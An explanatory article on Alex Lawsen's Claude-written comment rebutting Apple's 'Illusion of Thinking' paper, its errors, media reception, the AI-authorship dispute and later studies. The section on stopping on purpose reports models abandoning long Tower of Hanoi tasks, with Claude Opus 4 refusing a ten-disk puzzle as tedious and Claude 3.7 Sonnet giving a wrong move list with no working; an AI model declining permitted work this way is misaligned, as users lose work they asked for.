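# Alex Lawsen's "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking": its reception, its errors and what Lawsen said afterwards

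## The Apple paper and the comment written with Claude

"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" is a short comment on an Apple research paper about the limits of AI reasoning. Alex Lawsen posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 10 June 2025. Claude Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote most of the text and was listed as first author, with Lawsen second. Coefficient Giving's staff profile, *Alex Lawsen*, describes Lawsen as a senior program officer working on the governance of AI companies. The philanthropic funder was still called Open Philanthropy in June 2025.

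The Apple paper was famous within days. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* described readers on X declaring that Apple had debunked the hype around the leading models, which in their view only memorise patterns. A reply with a model as its lead author was bound to get attention, and on 13 June 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025) presented it as a detailed rebuttal. Some of the reply's arguments contain errors, and The Decoder reported that Lawsen soon explained they had meant it as a joke.

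### Reasoning models and their limits

A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens. A token is often a whole word, sometimes part of one, and in a list of numbers it may be a single digit or bracket. A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. As it works, it may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers usually call this working "thinking", but it consists of tokens like any other text, and each token takes computing time.

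Every model also has an output limit, the largest number of tokens it may produce in one response, counting both its working and its final answer. A limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for a short novel in English, but some puzzles have solutions far longer than that.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Researchers usually test reasoning models on mathematics problems and mark the final answer right or wrong. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) distrusted these tests because the problems, or similar ones, may have been in a model's training data. They pointed to AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, but the models did worse, which might mean that the 2024 problems had leaked into their training data. Competition problems also give researchers no way to make the same task gradually harder.

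The Apple team chose four puzzles and varied the number of pieces, N, in each. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers face each other across one empty square and have to change places by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the solver has to interleave lettered blocks from two stacks into one. The dispute that followed was mostly about the other two puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing.

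Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, all stacked on the left peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the right peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Apple's prompt numbered the disks from 1 (the smallest) and the pegs from 0 to 2, left to right. The model had to write each move as three numbers: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. The shortest solution for three disks has seven moves. The table shows each move in this format and the disks on each peg afterwards, listed from the bottom up.

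| Move | Written as | Left peg (0) | Middle peg (1) | Right peg (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| First | 1, 0, 2 | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| Second | 2, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| Fourth | 3, 0, 2 | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| Fifth | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sixth | 2, 1, 2 | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| Seventh | 1, 0, 2 | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

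The table also shows the general method. The first three moves carry the two smaller disks out of the way, the fourth moves the largest disk, and the last three put the smaller disks back on top of it. For N disks, the player solves the puzzle for N − 1 disks, moves the largest, and solves the puzzle for N − 1 disks again. The method is the same for any number of disks, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^N − 1. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767.

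River Crossing is a version of the old missionaries and cannibals puzzle. N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds only a few people and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too, because each agent fears that a rival will poach their client. Two pairs with a two-person boat can cross in five trips. One pair goes over and its agent comes back. Then both agents go over, and the other agent comes back and brings the remaining actor across. Apple used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more.

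The team ran every model 25 times on each puzzle at each size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Outsiders can read both models' reasoning, and each has a close counterpart that answers without reasoning, so the team could compare the two kinds directly. They also checked the final answers of OpenAI's o3-mini, whose reasoning is hidden.

A program graded each answer by extracting the model's list of moves and playing them through, checking each move against the rules and the final position against the goal. A Tower of Hanoi solution did not have to be the shortest, but it had to be complete, and a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. A general description of the method received no credit. The prompt also told the model to include the full list of moves for any solution it explored in its reasoning, which could use many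 tokens before it reached an answer.

### Collapse, and less thinking before it

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the long working helped and the reasoning models did better. Above a certain size, which differed by puzzle and by model, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it. Shojaee and colleagues call this an accuracy collapse.

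In Tower of Hanoi, accuracy dropped early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote in *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that Apple's chart showed less than 80% accuracy at seven disks and almost none at eight. He also noted that a patient seven-year-old can learn the game and that a first-year programming student can write code that solves it.

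As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more working. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they unexpectedly began to write less, even though Shojaee and colleagues reported that they were well below their token limits. The team saw this as a sign of a limit on how far extra computing at the time of answering can help.

The Apple team then added the recursive procedure, in pseudocode, to the usual Tower of Hanoi prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Scores did not improve, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The team had expected that following a given procedure would take much less work than devising one. They took the result as evidence that the models had trouble executing and checking steps, as well as finding a strategy.

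In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made about a hundred correct moves before its first error. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only eleven moves, it went wrong after about four. The difference puzzled the Apple team, who suggested that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so the model may have had few to learn from.

### What Apple measured and what it concluded

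These accuracy figures all measure how often a model wrote out a complete and faultless list of moves within its token budget. Shojaee and colleagues conclude, more broadly, that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that present approaches may be running into fundamental barriers. By generalizable reasoning they mean, roughly, the ability to work a problem out from its rules at any size, rather than matching it to patterns from training. In their limitations section, they concede that the puzzles test only a narrow range of reasoning and that they could not look inside most of the models.

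A model can get the list of moves wrong without failing in that way. Suppose it follows the correct method but gets one move in a hundred wrong, at random. It would then complete the 127 moves of the seven-disk puzzle without error about 28% of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks about 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never. On a chart, this would look like a collapse, even though the model's method and error rate are the same for ten disks as for seven.

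*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests an explanation along these lines. Models were asked for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the number of moves varied and the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, much as Apple had found, and the drop fitted a curve derived from the accumulation of small random errors. The paper concludes that reasoning had not failed. The result is good evidence about the falling scores, but it does not obviously explain why models wrote out less of their working when puzzles were harder.

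Apple later described the work more cautiously. The company presented the paper in December 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Apple's *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a preview of the event, repeats the findings about the collapse and the shrinking effort, then says only that the paper raises "crucial questions" about reasoning. In June, however, most of the excitement was about the broad claim, which the comment disputed.

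### The case made in the first version

The first version of the comment accepts that the scores fell as Apple reported. It blames the design of the experiments.

The comment begins by arguing that a model cannot be faulted for failing to give an answer that exceeds its output limit. The first version estimated that a Tower of Hanoi solution with N disks needs roughly 5 × (2^N − 1)² tokens, plus a constant. This formula assumes that each move takes about five tokens, and it squares the number of moves because it assumes the model has to write out the whole sequence again at every step. Six disks would then take about 20,000 tokens, seven about 81,000 and eight about 325,000. With a budget of 64,000, a model would run out of tokens at almost exactly the number of disks where Apple saw Claude's accuracy collapse, so the comment attributed the collapse to the output limit.

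"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" also says that models notice the problem and stop on purpose. According to 9to5Mac, the comment cited outputs in which a model wrote that the pattern continues but that it would stop there to save tokens. On this view, the model understood the puzzle and chose not to write out the remaining moves. Apple's grading program checked only for a full list of moves, so it gave a zero both to models that could not solve the puzzle and to models that could but stopped early.

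The comment makes a different complaint about River Crossing. Apple had tested models on versions of the puzzle with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. According to the comment, these versions have no solution, so every model was certain to score zero on them. Even a model that correctly answered that the puzzle was impossible would get the same score as one that wrote nonsense.

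The comment also calls it misleading to compare puzzles by the number of moves in the solution, as Apple did. Tower of Hanoi has a very long solution, but a simple rule determines each move, so the player never has to search. River Crossing has a short solution, but at each step the player has to choose among several possible boatloads and look ahead to see which of them lead to a dead end. If that is right, it explains why a model can manage a hundred moves of Tower of Hanoi but only four of River Crossing, without supposing, as the Apple team did, that the model had seen too few River Crossing puzzles in training.

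Finally, the comment reports a small experiment in which models had to write a Lua program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. The program needs only a few lines because it can use the same recursion as the three-disk example, moving the smaller disks aside, moving the largest, and bringing the smaller ones back. Running it produces all 32,767 moves. 9to5Mac reported that models including Claude, Gemini and o3 wrote correct programs without trouble, at a size far beyond the point where Apple had recorded complete failure. Lawsen considered this contrast decisive because the puzzle was the same and only the form of the answer had changed.

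The comment therefore advised test designers to check that a puzzle can be solved before scoring models on it, to measure difficulty by the computation a problem requires as well as the length of its solution, and to accept answers in more than one form, so that a test can "distinguish reasoning from typing". It described its experiment as preliminary and acknowledged that true algorithmic generalization was still a challenge for these models.

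## How the comment spread, and the dispute over naming Claude as an author

Parts of this argument were circulating on X before Lawsen posted anything. A user called scaling01 had rerun Apple's Tower of Hanoi test and shared outputs in which a model stopped partway through its list of moves. VentureBeat quotes the same user saying that every model must score zero above 13 disks "simply because they cannot output that much". *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) cited the rerun and gave complaints of this kind the look of a scientific paper, with an abstract, numbered equations and two authors with affiliations, so journalists now had a rebuttal to report instead of only threads.

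### The week after 10 June

Lawsen posted the comment on a Tuesday. That Friday, 13 June, 9to5Mac called it a detailed rebuttal and said it had come out that day. The report also altered a quotation that the comment relies on. In 9to5Mac's version, a model stops its list "to save tokens". In the output that Opus and Lawsen quote, the model stops "to avoid making this too long". A remark about tokens would suggest that the model was tracking its budget. A remark about length is weaker evidence of that, since people often cut long lists short for the same reason and a model could have learned the habit from their writing.

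On the same Friday, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World took the comment just as seriously in *Did Apple researchers overstate "The Illusion of Thinking" in reasoning models* (2025), though the post's writer was unsure who one of the authors was. In a longer piece, VentureBeat's staff said that they were not machine learning researchers and would not declare Apple wrong, but they also wrote that Lawsen and Claude "demonstrate" that many of the failures came from token limits. RCR Wireless, a telecoms trade publication, went further and opened *Anthropic fires back* by reporting that Apple's debunking of high-end AI "has been debunked". 9to5Mac, VentureBeat and RCR Wireless all repeated the claim about token limits, and none reported trying to check the arithmetic.

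News outlets described Lawsen in grander terms as the story spread. RCR Wireless correctly said that they worked on AI governance and policy at a funder. VentureBeat called them an "independent AI researcher and technical writer", and on 16 June Fudzilla's *Apple’s AI paper gets push-back from other boffins* (2025) called them a "top boffin".

Also on 16 June, Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, wrote on Bluesky that a "non-researcher" had submitted a joke paper with Claude as its main author, and linked to Lawsen's own explanation. Kellogg still thought the paper had identified real problems with Apple's work, such as the impossible puzzle. Lawsen posted the corrected second version the same day.

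Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people read or shared the comment. The Decoder quotes Lawsen calling it their first experience of "going properly viral", and Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, says that "zillions" reposted it. The only large number in Marcus's post, about 90,000 readers, refers to his own earlier essay defending Apple.

Marcus wrote these updates after Lawsen had explained the joke, and was most annoyed that the explanation had made so little difference. He complained that "loads of people" were still passing the comment around as if it were real and convincing, which he called pathetic.

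### What each side used it for

People who thought Apple had been unfair to language models used the comment's last line to sum up their view that the tests had measured typing. 9to5Mac suggested that the models' reasoning might be less brittle than the Apple paper implied, or perhaps than many said it implied. VentureBeat advised companies whose model fails a task to look at how they framed the task before blaming the model, because a test that demands every step may measure how much a model can output more than how well it can plan. RCR Wireless described a contest between firms, with Anthropic ahead in reasoning models and Apple behind.

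The typing argument spread easily because a reader could accept it without looking at any data. It seems silly to fail anybody for not writing out tens of thousands of moves. Very few of the people sharing the argument addressed the fact that Claude's scores had collapsed on puzzles with far shorter solutions.

Marcus used the comment to defend the Apple paper. He called it the most popular rebuttal of that paper, so when it turned out to be an "error-ridden joke", he could present Apple's critics as people grasping at anything. He concluded that what Apple had said "still looks to be basically correct". The comment's failure doesn't support that conclusion, because a bad objection to a claim is not evidence for the claim. Marcus also pointed out that nobody had convincingly answered his earlier essay, but that is weak support, since most essays go unanswered. His better evidence came from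 LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems whose designers tried to keep out anything the models might have seen in training. The models of mid-2025 scored zero on the hard problems, which is evidence, independent of Lawsen's comment, that those models had trouble with unfamiliar problems.

Apple's critics did not need the comment to make their case. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued seriously against Apple's reading in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. Chan accused the Apple team of the classic mistake of overlooking a mundane explanation of a test result in favour of the exciting one it was testing. He also asked why anyone should judge a language model without the tools it normally has, such as a program for running code. The Decoder reported Chan's argument in the same article as the news about the joke. Lawsen thanked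 Chan in the second version of the comment.

At least one later paper, "The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", answered the comment seriously. Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) reprinted its abstract on 21 June, five days after Kellogg's post about the joke. The abstract calls the work of "Opus and Lawsen (2025)" "a compelling critique" and accepts that the collapse Apple reported was an illusion created by the conditions of the experiment. But it objects to the comment's own experiment. It argues that writing a program to solve Tower of Hanoi is a different ability from carrying out the moves one by one, so success at the first does not show that a model can do the second. On this view, Apple had found a real but smaller problem than it supposed, a tendency to make mistakes during long stretches of exact, step-by-step work.

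That objection is a good one whether or not the comment was a joke. But the paper's own byline, Pro and Dantas, is odd because "Pro" is presumably Google's model Gemini Pro, named in the same way as "C. Opus". Economist Writing Every Day asked what Pro and Dantas believe about reasoning without asking whether Pro was a person.

### "C. Opus, Anthropic"

The first version's byline shortened Claude's name to "C. Opus" and gave its affiliation as Anthropic. Readers who knew Anthropic's products would recognize the reference, but others missed it or were unsure. ChatGPT Is Eating the World said only that the name "may refer to Claude Opus". RCR Wireless took the byline to mean that Anthropic itself had written the reply, and reported that the company had hit back at Apple. Its editors later added a correction, which also mentions that Lawsen had described the paper as a joke, but they left much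 of the original story unchanged below it.

The mistake mattered because Apple had tested one of Anthropic's models. Readers of the original RCR Wireless story would have thought Anthropic was defending its own product, when the only human author worked elsewhere.

The second version lists Lawsen as the sole author. In it, they wrote that Claude Opus deserved to be first author but that arXiv's policies did not allow it, and they explained who had done what. arXiv keeps old versions of papers, so the first version still shows the original byline.

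arXiv had announced the policy more than two years earlier, at the start of 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT became popular. It reasoned that a computer program cannot take responsibility for a paper's contents or agree to arXiv's terms and conditions (reprinted in infoDOCKET, 2023). Monperrus quotes the rules in *Policies on Generative AI for Scholarly Writing*. Authors must report any significant use of AI tools, and everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". AI tools "should not be listed as an author".

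The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which sets standards for academic journals, took the same position within a fortnight. COPE (2023) adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot hold or license copyright, or declare whether it has a conflict of interest. The comment is a clear example of the problem with conflicts of interest, because its first author was a Claude model writing about an experiment in which another Claude model had done badly. Readers would have expected a declaration from a human author at Anthropic, but it is hard to say what a declaration from Claude would mean.

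### Doing the work and answering for it

The person named on a byline usually does the work, gets the credit and answers for it afterwards. With the comment, these roles did not all belong to the same party. Claude did most of the writing, and Lawsen thought that whoever did the work should get the credit. Many sciences list the main contributor first, so Lawsen had a fair point by that convention. Putting only a human name on text that a model wrote can also look like taking credit for somebody else's work.

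arXiv and COPE tie credit to the third thing. To them a name on a paper is partly a promise that someone will deal with the consequences if the paper is wrong. What happened that June shows why they care about it. When critics found errors, Lawsen was the one who had to post a corrected version and explain in public how the thing had come about. Claude had no reputation to lose over it and no way of deciding to withdraw the paper.

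The rule requires disclosure of what a model did, and the second version complied by describing Claude's part in words. That description was probably more informative than the byline, which had left one blog guessing and led a trade publication to the wrong author.

The philosopher Neil Levy has made the best case against the responsibility test. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024), he grants that an AI cannot answer for a paper, but points out that many human authors cannot either. A large medical study may have a statistician who barely understands the hypothesis and a clinician who could not check the statistics. Sometimes nobody on the team can vouch for the whole study. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks that every author contribute substantially to the design of the work, draft or review the text, approve the final version and be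 accountable for all of it. Levy thinks many people whom medical journals now credit as authors would not meet these requirements.

Levy sees three possible solutions. Journals could drop the accountability requirement and give authorship to anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution, in which case some AI systems may already qualify. They could enforce the strict rule and move many human authors into a lesser category, which Levy calls "authorship-lite". Or they could ask each author to take responsibility only for their own part. Levy notes that the last option would disturb existing practice least and would still exclude AI, because a model cannot take responsibility even for its own part.

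Claude would therefore have a claim to authorship of the comment only if journals dropped accountability altogether. Levy's argument is also weaker here than in his own examples, which are studies too big for any one person to grasp. The comment was a few pages long, and Lawsen could have checked every line.

Publishers have not become more open to AI authors since. The Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computer science, says in the policy that Monperrus quotes that AI tools cannot be authors "under any conditions". The ICMJE added a section on AI when it revised its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). That section again bars AI tools from authorship, according to Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, a summary by a company that sells services to authors. The bioRxiv and medRxiv servers, for biology and medicine, are stricter still. openRxiv's *How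 we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), from October, requires every author to be a verifiable human being with an affiliation, so that there is an organisation to contact if someone alleges fraud.

arXiv has kept its rule and added a penalty. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors who plainly had not checked what a model wrote for them would lose the right to post for a year. After that, 404 Media reported, they would have to get each paper through peer review elsewhere before arXiv would take it. Dietterich's examples of plain evidence were invented references and stray remarks from the model to its user. FlowingData (2026) put it as a ban on slop, with AI itself still allowed, and CERN Courier described the change as enforcement of standards that arXiv already had. The pressure behind it is easy to see. Boboris (2026),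 in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 40,363 submissions for September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024, and says that AI tools are helping to drive the rise.

Very few people commented publicly on the listing of Claude in particular. VentureBeat thought it important that a reasoning model had co-written a defence of reasoning models. Marcus mentioned the "pen name" in passing and directed his anger at the errors and the people sharing them. No named critic seems to have objected to the byline itself, so the dispute over it was mostly about arXiv's rules.

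### Who introduced the token error

Claude's name at the top of the comment made it natural to blame Claude for the mistakes. Marcus quotes a computational linguist who called the comment an "LLM-generated debunking" and "weak at best". The Decoder said that Lawsen had Claude write the comment and that it contained many mistakes. Neither says outright that Claude introduced the mistakes, but most readers would assume so.

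The paper's best-known error is its claim that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves. According to the first footnote of the second version, a human reader suggested this change to Claude's draft, which had assumed linear growth and was much nearer the truth. The mistaken formula then became the paper's main explanation of Apple's results.

This is Lawsen's account of their own drafting, and it clears Claude of only one error. The models' checking also seems to have been poor. The first version thanks OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 for helpful comments, so at least three models had some part in a text published with the wrong formula.

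The source of other mistakes is unknown. For example, the first version's reference list gives the Apple paper an arXiv number from January 2025, about five months before Apple posted it. Language models often produce wrong references like this, but so do people who copy a line from the wrong place. Under arXiv's rules, Lawsen was responsible for the number either way, because he had signed the paper.

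## Errors in the comment and the arguments that survive

### Output limits

The formula in the first version counts tokens as if a model wrote out its growing list of moves again at every step. For a solution of M moves, the model would write M(M + 1)/2 moves in total, or about 5M² tokens at ten tokens per move. The first version gave the figure as five tokens per move, a slip that Opus and Lawsen admit in an appendix to the second.

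Rearranged, the formula gives log₂√(L/5) as the largest number of disks whose solution fits within L tokens. This is about 6.8 disks for 64,000 tokens and 7.1 for 100,000. The comment's first version gave 7–8 and 8, which happened to be closer to the point where Claude's scores collapsed.

Apple's prompt does ask for a complete list of moves in the working, so the assumption had some basis. But several readers told Lawsen that models given a large puzzle write the list once, at the end, instead of repeatedly rewriting it. Apple's scores also rule out the formula. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles. By the formula in the first version of Lawsen's comment, each of those solutions would have taken about 325,000 tokens, five times the model's limit.

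The second version assumes that the model writes the list once, at ten tokens per move. The difference is enormous.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, list written once | Tokens, first version's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,000 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 325,000 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 335 million |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 5.4 billion |

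A model with 64,000 tokens has room to write out the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one, so the complaint was right about the 15-disk puzzle. Apple dropped all results above 12 disks from its revised paper. At eight disks, though, a model could write the whole list of moves 25 times within the limit. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus granted that Apple should have dealt with the problem of very long answers, but pointed out that this problem could not explain failures at eight disks. He was right, and Lawsen effectively concedes the point in the second version of the comment.

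### Stopping on purpose

The second version instead proposes that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Its evidence is one sentence from one output. Sukhareva objected in *On Illusion of Thinking* that a single screenshot from X cannot support a general claim about how models behave. This criticism of the comment is fair, but better evidence for the idea exists elsewhere.

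Lawrence Chan reran Apple's test. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without any working. Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to try, and called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone". The Apple team had been surprised that models wrote less working on harder puzzles. Chan thought this happened because the models had given up on the long solution and so had little left to work through.

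A year later, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues at MIT ran a larger study, *Lost in Context* (2026). They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, all of which fitted within the models' limits. They used a panel of language models to search the reasoning for remarks that the task was too long or too much to complete, and counted a failure as giving up if the model made such a remark and abandoned the attempt. By this measure, giving up accounted for 73.4% of the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% of those of DeepSeek-R1, the two models at the centre of Apple's study. The figure was 10.7% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

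The MIT team also asked the models afterwards how many tokens their answers had needed. On average, the estimates were about 24% too high where a model had made such a remark and about 19% too low where it had not. This fits the second version's suggestion of misjudgement quite well.

These percentages pool puzzles of every size, so they don't show why Claude failed at eight disks. For that puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move usually came around move 50 of 255, though another passage of the same paper says around move 40. A model that had followed the method and then stopped early would have left a short list of correct moves. A wrong move near the fiftieth means that it was still writing and had lost its place. A model that skipped the working and just wrote out a list, as Chan saw, might make the same kind of early mistake, but Chan saw this starting at nine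 disks, and Claude's scores had already collapsed at eight.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), at Spain's national research council, tested the explanation more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last moves had reached, so no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did even worse. They began to struggle at four disks, mostly by shuffling disks back and forth without breaking any rules. Each setup had only ten trials per puzzle size, and Gemini was the only model tested, but if long answers had been the whole problem, short ones should have helped more.

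The MIT study contains a similar warning. The team retrained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no remarks about length. On seven-disk puzzles, which were left out of the retraining, such remarks became about half as common, but the success rate rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one puzzle in 30 to two. Stopping on purpose probably explains much of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did on the largest puzzles, but it leaves the failures at about eight disks largely unexplained.

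### Small errors in long lists

"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" also rejects the accumulation of small random errors as an explanation. It calculates the effect for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of the ten-disk solution, assuming that tokens are independent of each other. An accuracy of 99.99% per token gives a 37% chance of a perfect list, and 99.9% gives less than 0.005%. For the 2,550 tokens of the eight-disk solution, the same accuracies give about 77% and 8%.

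Opus and Lawsen reject this argument because it assumes that models cannot notice their own limitations and adapt to them. Sukhareva objected instead that nobody had measured the 99.99% and that the steps of a solution are not independent, since later moves should get easier once a model has found the pattern. Her second point is reasonable, but dependence between steps can also compound errors, because one misplaced disk spoils every move that relies on it.

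Apple tested a related idea, that random token choice causes the collapse. Models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Shojaee and colleagues set it to zero for DeepSeek-R1, so that the model always chose the most likely token. Its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Randomness is therefore an unlikely cause, but this doesn't rule out an accumulation of small errors, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

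### River Crossing

The comment is right that Apple's puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three had no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the general rule that a boat for two can bring up to three pairs across, a boat for three up to five, and a boat for four any number.

Opus and Lawsen go too far, though, when they say that models scored zero on these puzzles for correctly recognising them as unsolvable. They quote no output in which a model did so.

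Apple's revised paper removes the puzzles with six or more pairs. In the appendix, Apple calls them "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities" but never says plainly that they were impossible. Apple's stronger reply on the main point, which Sukhareva also made, is that the models' accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, a puzzle solvable in 11 trips. Removing the impossible puzzles therefore shortens Apple's chart but doesn't change where the collapse occurs.

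The cause of the failure at three pairs is less clear. The Apple team suspected that examples were rare on the web, but Chan quickly found solutions under the puzzle's older names, including on Wikipedia. Chan also noticed that models did much better when the prompt used jealous husbands or missionaries and cannibals instead of actors and agents. This contradicts the guess about rare examples, but it also suggests that the models were partly recalling a solution, as the Apple team suspected more generally.

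The Spanish team reran River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably took 100 pairs across, in up to 200 moves. This is impressively accurate but needs hardly any planning, because two whole pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same two trips can repeat until everyone is over. This method never separates an actor from their agent, and it takes 197 trips for 100 pairs.

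The puzzles with four and five pairs and a boat for three were the hardest. A full boat of three always splits a pair, and few sequences of trips avoid a forbidden meeting. Gemini used the most tokens on these puzzles and succeeded least often. Difficulty did not rise with the number of pairs, so the result supports the comment's claim that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. It is weaker evidence about Apple's original scores, because the team tested a newer model.

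### Complexity labels

Opus and Lawsen used the same claim to explain why a model could make a hundred correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the three-pair River Crossing puzzle is too small for its difficulty to matter. They have a point if we only count arrangements, since six people and a boat on two banks have at most 128, against 6,561 for eight disks on three pegs. But the comment's argument is stronger, because a player who knows the rule for Tower of Hanoi never has to search those 6,561 arrangements, while a player new to River Crossing has to search at least some of the 128.

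The comment's attempt to make the distinction rigorous went badly. Its first version labelled River Crossing NP-hard and Blocks World PSPACE, without citing a source for either. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. PSPACE is a broader class that covers problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and it probably includes much harder problems.

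Chan objected to both labels. A short program can check a Blocks World solution quickly, as Apple's grader did, so the PSPACE label was wrong or at best uninformative. River Crossing is known to be NP-hard if the puzzle-setter may choose any rules about who can be together, but Chan doubted that this held for the version with actors and agents. The second version of the comment drops River Crossing from its table and says that a program can find a nearly shortest Blocks World solution in time proportional to the number of blocks, while finding the shortest is NP-hard.

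In the second version, the correction led to a new complaint that Apple's prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves" in Blocks World, although the grader accepted any valid solution. Models may therefore have tried to solve a harder problem than the one Apple scored. The prompt printed in Apple's revised paper lacks the word "minimum". The complaint is a sensible point about test design, but the comment offers no evidence that the wording changed any scores. Apple also used the same pattern of blocks at every size, so the difficulty of the general problem may be a poor guide to the difficulty of these puzzles.

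The wrong arXiv number for the Apple paper survived the revision. It belongs to DeepSeek's report on R1, as Apple's own reference list confirms.

### The program test

Lawsen ran the Lua test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and reported "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. The comment gives no success rate or number of attempts, and Lawsen wrote in a footnote that the budget was too small for a proper sample. The result is plausible because the program is a standard textbook exercise, but for the same reason it proves little. Sukhareva thought the models had almost certainly memorised the code.

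Marcus compared the test to a mathematics exam. A student might complain about integrating by hand when software gives the answer instantly, but the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. Apple makes the same comparison in its revised paper. Marcus thinks retrieving known code is different from understanding the puzzle and will not help much with a new problem.

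Chan replied that hardly anyone could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. Chan would write a script instead, and considered knowing when to do so part of the intelligence that matters. Chan saw an inability to carry out thousands of steps by hand as a much narrower failing than an inability to reason.

Apple and Lawsen disagree less than they seem to. Apple had already found that giving models the algorithm did not help them, and its revised paper reports the same for Checker Jumping. Lawsen found that the models could supply the algorithm themselves. Both results suggest that the models have trouble carrying out the steps. The remaining disagreement is about whether that counts as a failure of reasoning, which having models write more Lua programs will not settle.

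### Long move-by-move execution in 2026

In *LEAD*, a paper from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple itself, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) combined the two findings in this way. They cite the comment as evidence that the models' planning is sound, though they say the programs were in Python. They gave o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking the solution strategy and studied how well the models carried it out without tools.

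Models generally did better when asked for one move at a time and shown only the current position than when asked for the whole list of moves. In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move in puzzles with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost free of errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. These errors occurred because, when updating the board, o4-mini tended to drop one checker from a long row of identical ones and GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

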